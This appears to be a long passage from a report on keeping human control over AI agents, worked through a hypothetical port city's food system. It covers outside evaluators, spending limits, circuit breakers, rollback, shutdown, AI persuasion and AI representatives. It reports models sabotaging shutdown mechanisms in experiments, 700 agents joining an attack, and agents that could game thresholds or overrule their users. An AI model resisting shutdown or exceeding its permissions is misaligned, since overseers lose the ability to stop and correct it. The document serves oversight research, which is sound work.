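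A careful outside reader can still find a lot. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of AI automating research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR judged the report's evidence inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require some redactions. METR's first assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, and METR took no payment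 for it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The deeper access led METR to a more worrying conclusion than Anthropic's. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The public can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

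OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as the assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo stresses its right to publish the limits of its work. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

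Critics told NPR that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September.

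Gyges (2026) complains more broadly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its government examiners. Gyges was writing before METR published its autumn findings, which show that it will disagree with Anthropic in public. But METR still has no power to make the company change anything. Governments could supply that power, though Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments currently have the expertise or money to oversee agents well.

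The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a commitment to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its pilot as meeting the accord's commitments. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, so a company can apparently meet them while deciding for itself how much its assessors may see. The companies also choose their own auditors, as Enron did.

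Interviewing employees, one part of this work, would be harder in an AI-run society. Resident inspectors learn a lot from employees, who know where the problems are and may be worried enough to mention them. METR was able to interview about fifteen people at Anthropic, but an inspector at the port city's food company might find only agents to interview.

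## Limiting, stopping and reversing what AI systems do

Suppose an inspector in the port city finds the grain store half empty. The council has to act on a food system that none of its members understands. It could cut the agents' spending, freeze their orders, restore last week's delivery plan or switch everything off. Its chances of success depend on how many different actions it can take and whether people can still eat afterwards.

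### How many responses a regulator needs

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) proves a limit on what a small set of responses can achieve. Suppose 1,000 different disturbances, such as a flooded road or a mill fire, could hit the food supply, and the council has 10 possible responses. A table of the outcomes would have a row for each disturbance and a column for each response, with each cell showing the result of using that response against that disturbance.

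Assume that if the council always responded in the same way, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome. Then no outcome appears twice in the same column. With 10 columns, an outcome can appear at most 10 times in the whole table, so it can cover at most 10 disturbances. To cover all 1,000, the council must accept at least

1,000 / 10 = 100

kinds of outcome. Bad choices would leave more than 100, but no choices, however clever, could leave fewer. The limit comes from the arrangement of the table, so a better computer wouldn't remove it. This is the law of requisite variety, and to guarantee a single outcome the council would need 1,000 responses.

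People rarely need a single outcome, though. Ashby counts regulation as successful if the outcome stays within an acceptable set. If the council only wants every household to have enough to eat, it can accept late bread, dull bread or rice. Ten responses might be enough if 100 outcomes are acceptable, and two might be enough if 500 are.

Buffers reduce the number further. With a full grain store, hundreds of different delays all have the same outcome, which is that people still have bread. If each outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum falls from 100 to 100/*k*. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, moving more or moving less.

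This is a good reason to think people could have basic control without controlling the details. Ashby also expected anyone dealing with a very large system to "give up any ambition to know the whole system" and look for partial knowledge that was enough for their purpose.

But even a coarse goal can require many responses, or very strong ones. A dam's operators must open the gates in a flood and close them in a drought, so they need to know which is coming. A heater that can only be on or off will keep a room comfortable on most days, but Chin and colleagues point out that it must also be powerful enough for a blizzard. A grain reserve that gets the city through one bad harvest may be empty by the third. An agent working against the council could look for a disturbance that none of the council's responses covers.

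Switching a system off replaces many possible outcomes with one, which helps only if people can tolerate that outcome. They could easily do without an agent that recommends films, but not without one that supplies all their food.

### Limits set in advance

People can limit what an agent does without understanding how it thinks, because an agent acts through ordinary software. As the law professor Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop*, a model asked to send an email only produces a request. Another program, which holds the account password, sends the email. The port city's payment software could refuse any purchase above $50,000, whatever reason the food agent gave.

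An agent might get around a spending limit by splitting a large purchase into small ones or by recruiting other agents. If 200 agents can each spend $50,000 a day, together they can spend $10 million, so the city also needs a limit on the total. Permissions can also go to the wrong person. Perez describes an agent that deleted its files and gave its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

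With staged release, the council would give a new routing agent one district at first, and add others only if the results met a standard set beforehand. Small trials can miss rare faults. If the agent serves 1,000 households without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean failing 3,000 households in a city with a million households. A trial could also miss harms that take years to appear, or that arise only when the agents of many districts interact.

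Delays are most useful before acts that nobody can undo. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that can isolate an email or cut off a user's session by itself, but needs a person's permission to wipe data. It also tries each action on a simulated copy of the network first, to check whether the action would cut off a server that everything else depends on. In the port city, the food agent might have to wait a day before selling reserve grain abroad. The wait achieves nothing if nobody reviews the sale, which is likely if too many actions need approval and reviewers develop approval fatigue. Waiting can also do harm, for example when an agent needs to shut a gas valve.

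The city could also divide the food system into independent parts. If each of ten districts had its own agents and stores, the council could stop one district's agents and feed its residents from the other nine, which would each have to supply about 11% more. Ten small systems would cost more to run than one large one, and they might be less separate than they looked. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another. Perez reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them joined the attack.

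### Circuit breakers in stock markets

An automatic halt stops a system when a measurement crosses a threshold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that such a halt can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the problem. Stock exchanges have used automatic halts for decades.

US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987. The breakers did not trigger in the flash crash of May 2010, because the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index and the index fell only about 9%. A five-second pause in trading of one important futures contract did help, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software imposed it without anyone having to work out why the trading programs were selling. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, found in their joint report that year that selling pressure eased during the pause, and that prices steadied and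 began to recover soon after it.

Regulators then added pauses for individual shares, and later price bands that block trades too far from a share's recent average price. They also lowered the market-wide thresholds. Under the rules in force since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13%, unless the fall comes near the end of the day, and stops until the next day if the index falls 20%. The 7% threshold stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Prices kept falling for a while afterwards because the pauses had no effect on the virus, but the market reopened in an orderly way each time.

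Halts can also make things worse. On 24 August 2015 the new rules caused nearly 1,300 pauses in individual shares and funds. Traders then struggled to value funds that held paused shares, because the pauses had removed information they needed. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, and it closed the market early that day. Three days later it ended trading within half an hour of the opening, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before it could stop them. The authorities suspended it that night.

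Exchanges have some advantages the port city would lack. They can measure prices accurately and immediately, and shares don't spoil during a 15-minute trading halt. The city could copy the method for some purposes, such as freezing grain exports whenever the reserve falls below 60 days' supply. It would have to weigh the grain independently and choose a threshold that left time to act, because an agent could learn to keep the reserve just above it.

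The agents also must not be able to change the halt mechanism. Perez cites Triton, malware built to reprogram the controllers that could safely shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant. Investigators found it in 2017 only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

### Undoing what an agent has done

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes rollback as returning an agent to a saved checkpoint and then taking a compensating action for each thing it has done since. If the food agent pays the wrong supplier, restoring its memory from the day before will erase its record of the payment, but the money will still have to be recovered from the supplier.

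Few AI systems can yet undo what they have done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any kind of rollback. The rarest kind reversed effects outside the agent, such as payments and deletions.

Rollback can cause damage too. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how people could recover from them, and warns that an action's class can depend on the circumstances. People can reverse a change to a file by restoring a saved copy, but this may erase a colleague's later work. Someone can delete a public message, but people who have already read it may remember what it said.

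Mistakes also get harder to reverse with time. If a mistaken order leads to three more decisions within an hour, and each of those leads to three more in the next, the fifth hour alone adds 243. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few moments earlier. Some shares had sold for a cent. Any cutoff would have left some losses in place, and a person who had sold at 59% below the earlier price got nothing back. The exchanges could cancel so many trades only because they had a complete record, the errors were hours old and the law let them impose the decision on both sides.

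Someone must also be responsible for correcting what an agent has done wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this responsibility to whoever controls the environment in which the agent acts. In the port city, the bank would reverse the payments and the warehouse would recall the flour.

### Shutting a system down

Perez identifies six places where someone could halt a running agent, and something may escape the halt at each of them.

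| What people switch off | What may remain |
|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions it has already issued |
| The agent's access to a tool | Other tools or routes to the same end |
| The server running the agent's program | A copy of the program started elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The program, with requests already under way |
| The supply of processors | Processors that the operator already has |
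| The electricity | Effects on other systems, and possibly no usable log of what happened |

Different companies usually control these places, so no single company or public body can stop everything. The firm that trained the model can stop it from answering, but can't switch off the computer running the agent's program. The bakery that uses the agent may be able to cut off the agent's tools, but can't stop the model.

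The order of a shutdown also matters. Operators shut down a chemical plant in a fixed sequence, because if they simply cut the power, the heat and pressure inside could cause an explosion or a leak. The port city might first block new orders, then let the trucks on the road finish their deliveries, and only then turn off the routing agent.

An agent may also resist being shut down. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs, even when told to allow the shutdown. Most of the models were more likely to resist when that instruction was moved to the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that take priority over a user's messages.

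These situations were artificial, and models often identify such situations as possible tests. In more realistic scenarios, the rate of resistance was about 16%. Perez found only two cases of a system resisting a stop among 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI. One was a robotaxi that drove away from a police officer in 2022. But most of those incidents involved systems that could hardly have resisted, so the low number is weak evidence that capable agents won't resist. Putting the means of stopping an agent out of its reach is safer than relying on it to stop when told.

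### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and other organisations temporarily restricted access to their own websites because of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of sites use. Security researchers had found the flaws during audits with OpenAI and Google models, and emergency fixes came out on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that news of the flaws leaked early, and that many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes.

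Their response was coarse in Ashby's sense. Restricting access makes a site harder to attack by any method, so the owners didn't have to know which method attackers would use. The restrictions also shut out some of the people the site was for.

By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). It is hard to say how much the restrictions helped, because the fixes were also available by then.

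These organisations were in a good position to act because each controlled its own site and most readers could manage without it for a while. The restrictions also only allowed time for a repair that somebody else knew how to make. If the port city's food payments ran on PHP, closing the payment site for a day would be a nuisance, but people would go hungry if it stayed closed for a month. Because so many sites depended on the same language, all their owners faced the decision in the same week.

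### Why a right to stop can be empty

Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In 972 of them, about 80%, nobody stopped the system. In 340 of those cases, someone could have stopped it and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the legal authority (506 cases) or the technology (126) to do it was missing. For agents, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

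The figures are rough, partly because the database records harms and so leaves out many cases in which a system was stopped before it did any. The large share of legal gaps depends partly on a decision to count deepfakes as a legal problem. Of the 30 agent cases in which technology was missing, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. Even so, the results suggest that giving the port city's council the legal right to stop its agents would solve only part of the problem.

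The lack of a fallback is probably the most serious obstacle. Perez imagines an agent that diverts a country's electricity to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Officials stop the agent, but the plants take days to recover and people have nothing else to drink. Something similar nearly happened without any AI in September 2026, when a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. If a council knows that stopping its agents will cause a disaster, it may not stop them until they have caused a worse one.

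Stopping may also give rivals an advantage. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a filter to block the known way around the models' safeguards. The order shows that a government can stop a leading model within hours. But Anthropic argued that other public models had comparable abilities. If so, the order mostly sent users to its competitors. A port that halted its cranes for a month could likewise lose its shipping permanently to a neighboring port.

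Finally, an order may not be carried out. The council may send it to a company that controls only one of the six places, or to officials who no longer know how to carry it out. People also often fail to use a stop that works. Perez cites a finding that pilots break off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to do so every time.

### What keeps the right usable, and what it costs

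Practice helps people use a stop control when they need it. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind people of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, it was stopped within about two minutes, though two accidents can't prove that the campaign caused the faster response.

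The port city could rehearse by turning off the food agents in one district for a day each month. Residents would get late deliveries, clerks would work overtime, and the test might go wrong. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 began during a test of how the reactor would respond to a loss of power. The city would be wise to start with a small district and have the agents ready to take over again.

The city also needs people who can do the work by hand. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and restored power manually within about six hours. Power might have taken longer to restore on a more automated grid with fewer people who knew the equipment. These skills fade without use, so the city would have to pay people to practise work that agents do better.

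Stocks and manual work can partly replace each other. Suppose that clerks and drivers without AI can supply a share *m* of the city's food, and that repairing or replacing the agents takes *T* days. To feed everyone in the meantime, the city needs a reserve of at least

(1 − *m*) × *T*

days' supply. If people can supply 40% and the repair takes 20 days, 12 days' supply is enough. If their skills fade until they can supply only 10%, the city needs 18. If nobody can repair the agents and a replacement takes 100 days, it needs 90. The formula assumes that people can get the food out of the store, which they should also rehearse.

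Reserves tie up money and grain spoils, and spare capacity costs money too. Electricity grids keep enough spare capacity ready to survive the sudden loss of their largest power station, so some plants sit idle much of the time. A food company that kept spare trucks and drivers would charge more than a rival that didn't, so the city would probably have to either require every company to keep them or pay for them itself.

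Agreements between states could reduce the advantage that rivals gain when one state halts its AI systems. If two ports agreed to halt their cranes together whenever either found a dangerous fault, neither would lose ships to the other, but each would need to know that the other had stopped. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no inspections. Researchers have proposed chips that work only while someone keeps renewing a licence. These chips would make a halt easier to enforce, but few governments would accept them, because whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's economy.

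AI companies have shown some interest in slowing down together. In July 2026, 1,293 of their employees called for an international capacity to pace the development of automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed coordinated checkpoints, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez notes that these proposals concern how fast companies develop new systems. They do not cover how to stop a system already in use.

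### What the law requires

Few laws deal with stopping AI. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies and found binding requirements in seven. Only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop an AI system while it is running.

The EU's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Organisations that use such a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it is dangerous. No public authority has the right to use the stop procedure itself, though authorities can order a dangerous system off the market. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many AI agents may not count as high-risk even when the delayed obligations for high-risk systems take effect. They also consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited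 to systems meant to work largely without people.

Vietnam's law, which has applied since March 2026, goes further. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can order a suspension. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because no particular agency is in charge.

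The United States has no AI law that lets officials halt a running system, so the government used export controls against Anthropic in June. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July but not yet passed, would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

Other laws let people challenge individual decisions or claim compensation. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many important, fully automated decisions. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies from arguing in their defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, which had tried to avoid responsibility for wrong information from its chatbot. EU countries must extend product liability to software, including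 AI, by 9 December 2026.

Liability gives companies a reason to build good ways to limit and stop their systems, but compensation after a disaster such as a famine is a poor substitute for preventing it. Liability can also fall on the wrong person. Perez warns that an employee assigned to supervise a system may be blamed for failures they had no real power to prevent.

None of the forty documents fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may start again. The EU's law doesn't define a safe state. For the port city's food agents, a safe state would have to be one in which people can still eat. A stop button can't guarantee that unless there is grain in storage and people know how to deliver it.

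## Choosing goals together and acting through AI representatives

Suppose the port city has its food agents under control, with grain in storage and a working stop button. Somebody still has to decide the agents' goals. Residents want cheap bread, farmers upstream want the city to take less water, and the port's owners want to export more grain. Some of the people who will live with the decision longest are still children. So it matters which of these people control the agents.

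Even if every resident votes, there may be no single wish for the agents to carry out. Suppose the city has three districts of equal size, which rank three policies like this:

| District | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | Cheap bread | Clean river | Large reserve |
| Hill | Clean river | Large reserve | Cheap bread |
| Old Town | Large reserve | Cheap bread | Clean river |

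Two of three districts prefer cheap bread to a clean river, two prefer a clean river to a large reserve, and two prefer a large reserve to cheap bread. Whatever the council chooses, two districts would prefer one of the alternatives. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785. If the council votes on two of the policies and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins. An AI system that set the order of the votes could therefore choose the policy while counting every vote honestly. Residents need to understand their voting rules and keep human control of the agenda.

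### How people vote on things they don't understand

Most voters have never known much about policy, and political scientists have long asked how democracies manage anyway. One answer is that people vote on past results. They don't need to know how a government works, as long as they can tell whether life has improved and can replace the government if it hasn't. This works only if the results appear before the election, the government caused them, and voters have a real alternative.

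These conditions often fail even without AI. Andrew Healy and Gabriel Lenz found that American voters judge a president mainly on the economy in the election year, rather than over the whole term. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that voters in New Jersey beach towns punished Woodrow Wilson in 1916 for a series of shark attacks, though other researchers dispute their figures. In the port city, an agent that gained from its council's re-election could learn to release extra grain before each election. Like other ways of judging by results, voting would work better for things whose results show quickly, such as the bread supply, than for pensions. It would also achieve little if every party relied on the same agents.

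Voters can also follow somebody they trust. In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated, competing insurance proposals. Arthur Lupia found that voters who knew little about them, but knew which ones the insurance industry supported, voted much like well-informed voters. A signal like this works if the voter knows what the sender wants, or if the sender would be penalized for lying.

A chatbot's voting advice is harder to interpret than an interest group's. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared several chatbots with established online voting guides. *Don't ask AI for election advice* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and that some parties hardly appeared even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. Right-wing preferences tended to lead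 to the far-right PVV and left-wing ones to the green-left alliance (DutchNews.nl, 2025). Danish researchers also found that chatbots favour certain parties (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, 2026). Voters who follow the insurance industry's advice, or do the opposite, know what the industry wants. Nobody seems to have intended the Dutch chatbots' bias, so voters couldn't have allowed for it.

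Shared advice also removes one of the main advantages of a large electorate. Suppose 10,001 residents vote on a question that has a right answer, and each has a 51% chance of getting it right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if about 200 of them, or 2%, follow the same wrong advice, the majority will be right only about half the time.

Finally, voters can listen to rival advisers. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that even a naive decision-maker can reach the right decision if the advisers know the facts, can't make false claims without being caught, and have interests so opposed that one of them always gains by revealing what the others hide. AI advisers could have far more information than human ones. But people would still need to be able to check their claims, and the advisers would need to be real rivals.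 Two copies of one model might leave out the same thing even if they worked for different parties.

### How well AI persuades people

If residents get their political information from AI, whoever controls the AI might try to change their minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain talk with one of 19 models, most of which were told to persuade them on a political issue. The models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with facts and evidence. Telling them to do this made them 27% more persuasive than only telling them to persuade, whereas giving them personal information about the user added less than one percentage point. For one model, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

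The extra facts were often wrong. When a later version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors didn't seem to cause the persuasion, since telling a model to invent facts made it no more convincing. But the errors are still a problem for voters, because the most persuasive adviser may also be one of the least accurate.

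AI can now persuade people better than elite human debaters can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. After the debaters practised against the same AI, it still moved agreement by 4.1 points more than they did.

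The gap disappeared when the AI had to write at the debaters' length and pace. It normally sent 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The port city could apply this result by limiting the length and speed of AI messages during a campaign, without needing to understand why anyone changes their mind. That would not remove the danger entirely, because an AI as persuasive as a champion debater could still talk to every resident on the same evening.

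A campaign can influence a council by getting people to act as well as by changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people in Britain to consider real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the cause and got signatures from people who did. A city that watched only opinion polls could therefore miss a campaign that brought many supporters to a council meeting without changing anyone's opinion.

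All these people had agreed to have a political conversation for pay. AI persuasion seems much weaker in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot subtly argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fit naturally into the conversation. The other groups had a normal chatbot, and one of those groups finished with a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against the user's view.

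Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point, which could have been due to chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. In the hidden group, the subject never came up for 40% of people, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. People for whom it came up more often weren't more persuaded, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a full argument. The hidden group also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

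Velez and colleagues add that in one week of September 2026, only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude asked for a voting recommendation. They tested a deliberately restrained instruction on a single issue, so a determined company might have a larger effect. Even a one-point shift can decide a close election. But hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it by asking many chatbots the same questions every week.

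This is more reassuring about ordinary residents than about the mayor. A resident who asks an AI for a soup recipe gives it few chances to talk about the river. The mayor reads an AI's account of the city every morning and asks it what to do. Those exchanges are much closer to the conversations in which AI persuades well.

### Helping people deliberate

AI can also help people find out what they agree on. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues tested a system called the Habermas Machine in a large British study. Participants wrote down their opinions on a question, the system drafted a group statement, they criticised the draft, and the system revised it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the system beat human mediators at finding common ground and that the revised statements won more approval. The groups also ended up less divided.

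In its first draft, the system weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but it gave minorities extra weight when it revised the draft using the criticisms. Residents might disagree about whether this protects minorities fairly or rewards complaining. They should choose the weighting themselves, and they can do so without knowing how the model works, because anyone can count the opinions and compare them with the statement. Their approval doesn't show that a policy will work, though, since a group could agree on a reserve that is too small.

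Deliberation takes a lot of people's time. In the experiment in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people discussed a policy in groups of three, some of them after talking through their views with an AI. Of the 1,465 people recruited, 1,173 ended up in a group where everyone finished. About a fifth were lost, even though the task needed only three people online together. If the port city's million adults each spent 40 hours a year deliberating, it would take 40 million hours. An assembly of 150 people chosen by lot would need only 6,000 hours, but everyone else would have to trust it.

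### How an AI representative works

An AI representative would let people take part in meetings they can't attend. For example, it could speak for a nurse in the port city who works nights and can't go to meetings about the river. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where such agents already deliberate for their users.

Her agent first interviews her and keeps notes, which she can read and edit. She sets how often it looks for new discussions. When it finds one that its notes seem to cover, it writes an opinion on her behalf, ranks the statements that other agents have proposed, and may propose its own. The website then picks the winning statement with the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs and usually finds a winner even if majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

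Once a week, the nurse gets an email about one thing her agent has done. Another AI picks the action most likely to have misrepresented her. She can rewrite the opinion, withdraw it or tell the agent to try again, and the website recalculates the result.

The agents were not very good at sounding like particular people. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity to one another of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes did no better. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view was replacing the user's, though their test can't confirm it. If so, a vote among 54 agents could partly reflect the model's view, counted 54 times, instead of the users' views.

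People also rarely corrected their agents. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the website, only eight revised one. The others may have been satisfied, and they might check more carefully if the result affected their rent. But the same habit would leave a bad representative in place for years. A correction usually changed the agent's notes for the future but not its earlier opinions on similar questions, so an agent that submitted more opinions would leave more mistakes for its user to find.

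The port city could test its representatives without reading their notes. It could ask 1,000 randomly chosen residents to vote in person, then compare their votes with the ones their agents would have cast. If the agents supported a new dam by 60% to 40% and the residents opposed it by the same margin, the difference would be far too large to be due to chance. The city would also need to know who supplied the agents, because a company that represented both the nurse and the port's owners would have a reason to favour the more profitable customer.

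### Whether people could keep up with AI that serves nobody

Representatives would also have to compete with AI systems that don't serve anyone. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines the hopeful idea that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, people with similar resources would have one that gained them about as much flexible influence, such as money, computers, allies and other things useful for almost any goal. If this is true, people could have their aligned AI collect such influence now and decide later how to use it.

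The name comes from game theory. In a symmetrical game for two players, where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could steal it. Christiano applied the idea loosely to competition between people and AI. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and each copying its strategy, and expect to keep about 99% of the influence.

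But they also have to live. Suppose the AI spends everything on future influence and people spend only a tenth of what they have, using the rest for food, holidays and hospitals. The AI's share of future influence is then

1 / (1 + 0.1 × 99) = 1 / 10.9 ≈ 9%.

Christiano thought that people would suffer a one-time loss like this if they cared less about the long term, and that copying would then work as before. That is true only if people stop falling behind. If both sides earn the same return but people spend an extra 5% of their wealth every year, the AI's wealth will catch up with theirs in about 90 years.

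Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. Persuasion is one of the most serious. An unaligned AI could gain influence by changing what people want, and people can't simply copy this, because they want influence in order to fulfill the wishes they already have. An AI could also spread a disease or ruin a harvest, and people couldn't threaten it in the same way, because it doesn't get sick or need food. This gives it an advantage in bargaining too. If it doesn't care whether the port city starves, it can demand half the warehouses in return for leaving the grain alone. A thousand copies of one AI may also work together more easily than a thousand residents, who first have to agree on a policy.

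People could reduce some of these disadvantages. Grain reserves and vaccines make them less fragile, and rehearsed agreements help them act together. In the comments on the essay, the researcher Wei Dai suggested that copying successful strategies was really a goal, and Christiano agreed that the goal needed a better name.

Wei Dai's deeper objection was that an agent that respects its user's wishes also has to respect their mistakes, including a failure to understand a clever long-term plan. An unaligned AI doesn't have this constraint and can exploit those mistakes. If the nurse wants to sell her shares in the port to pay for a holiday, an agent that defers to her will sell them. An agent that refuses may protect her influence in ten years, but then the agent is in control.

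Christiano replied that people's wishes are broader than that. The nurse might want something like "make me money, and make sure I stay in charge of it". He thought her agent should follow what she would want if she thought it over, and considered this the only sensible reading because an ordinary user can't even tell whether they are in control. Wei Dai answered that Christiano's earlier work had used much smaller wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday. Another commenter, riceissa, pointed out that people often change their minds when they reflect, so an agent that acts on the views its user would eventually reach may do things the user objects to now. Christiano expected a good enough AI to judge correctly, on average, when its user would really want to be overruled.

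That answer isn't enough for basic control. If the nurse's agent acts on a prediction of what she would conclude after a year's thought, she can't easily tell a good prediction from an excuse. Wei Dai distinguished between understanding a plan and evaluating it, and a person could evaluate a plan with help from other AI systems. But the nurse's evaluation would be only as good as the methods for checking AI work. It would be safer for agents to use their own judgment about investments but get people's actual consent before trading away anything to do with food, safety or votes. The drawback is that people would lose some influence to AI systems that don't need consent.

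### Whether to hand decisions over

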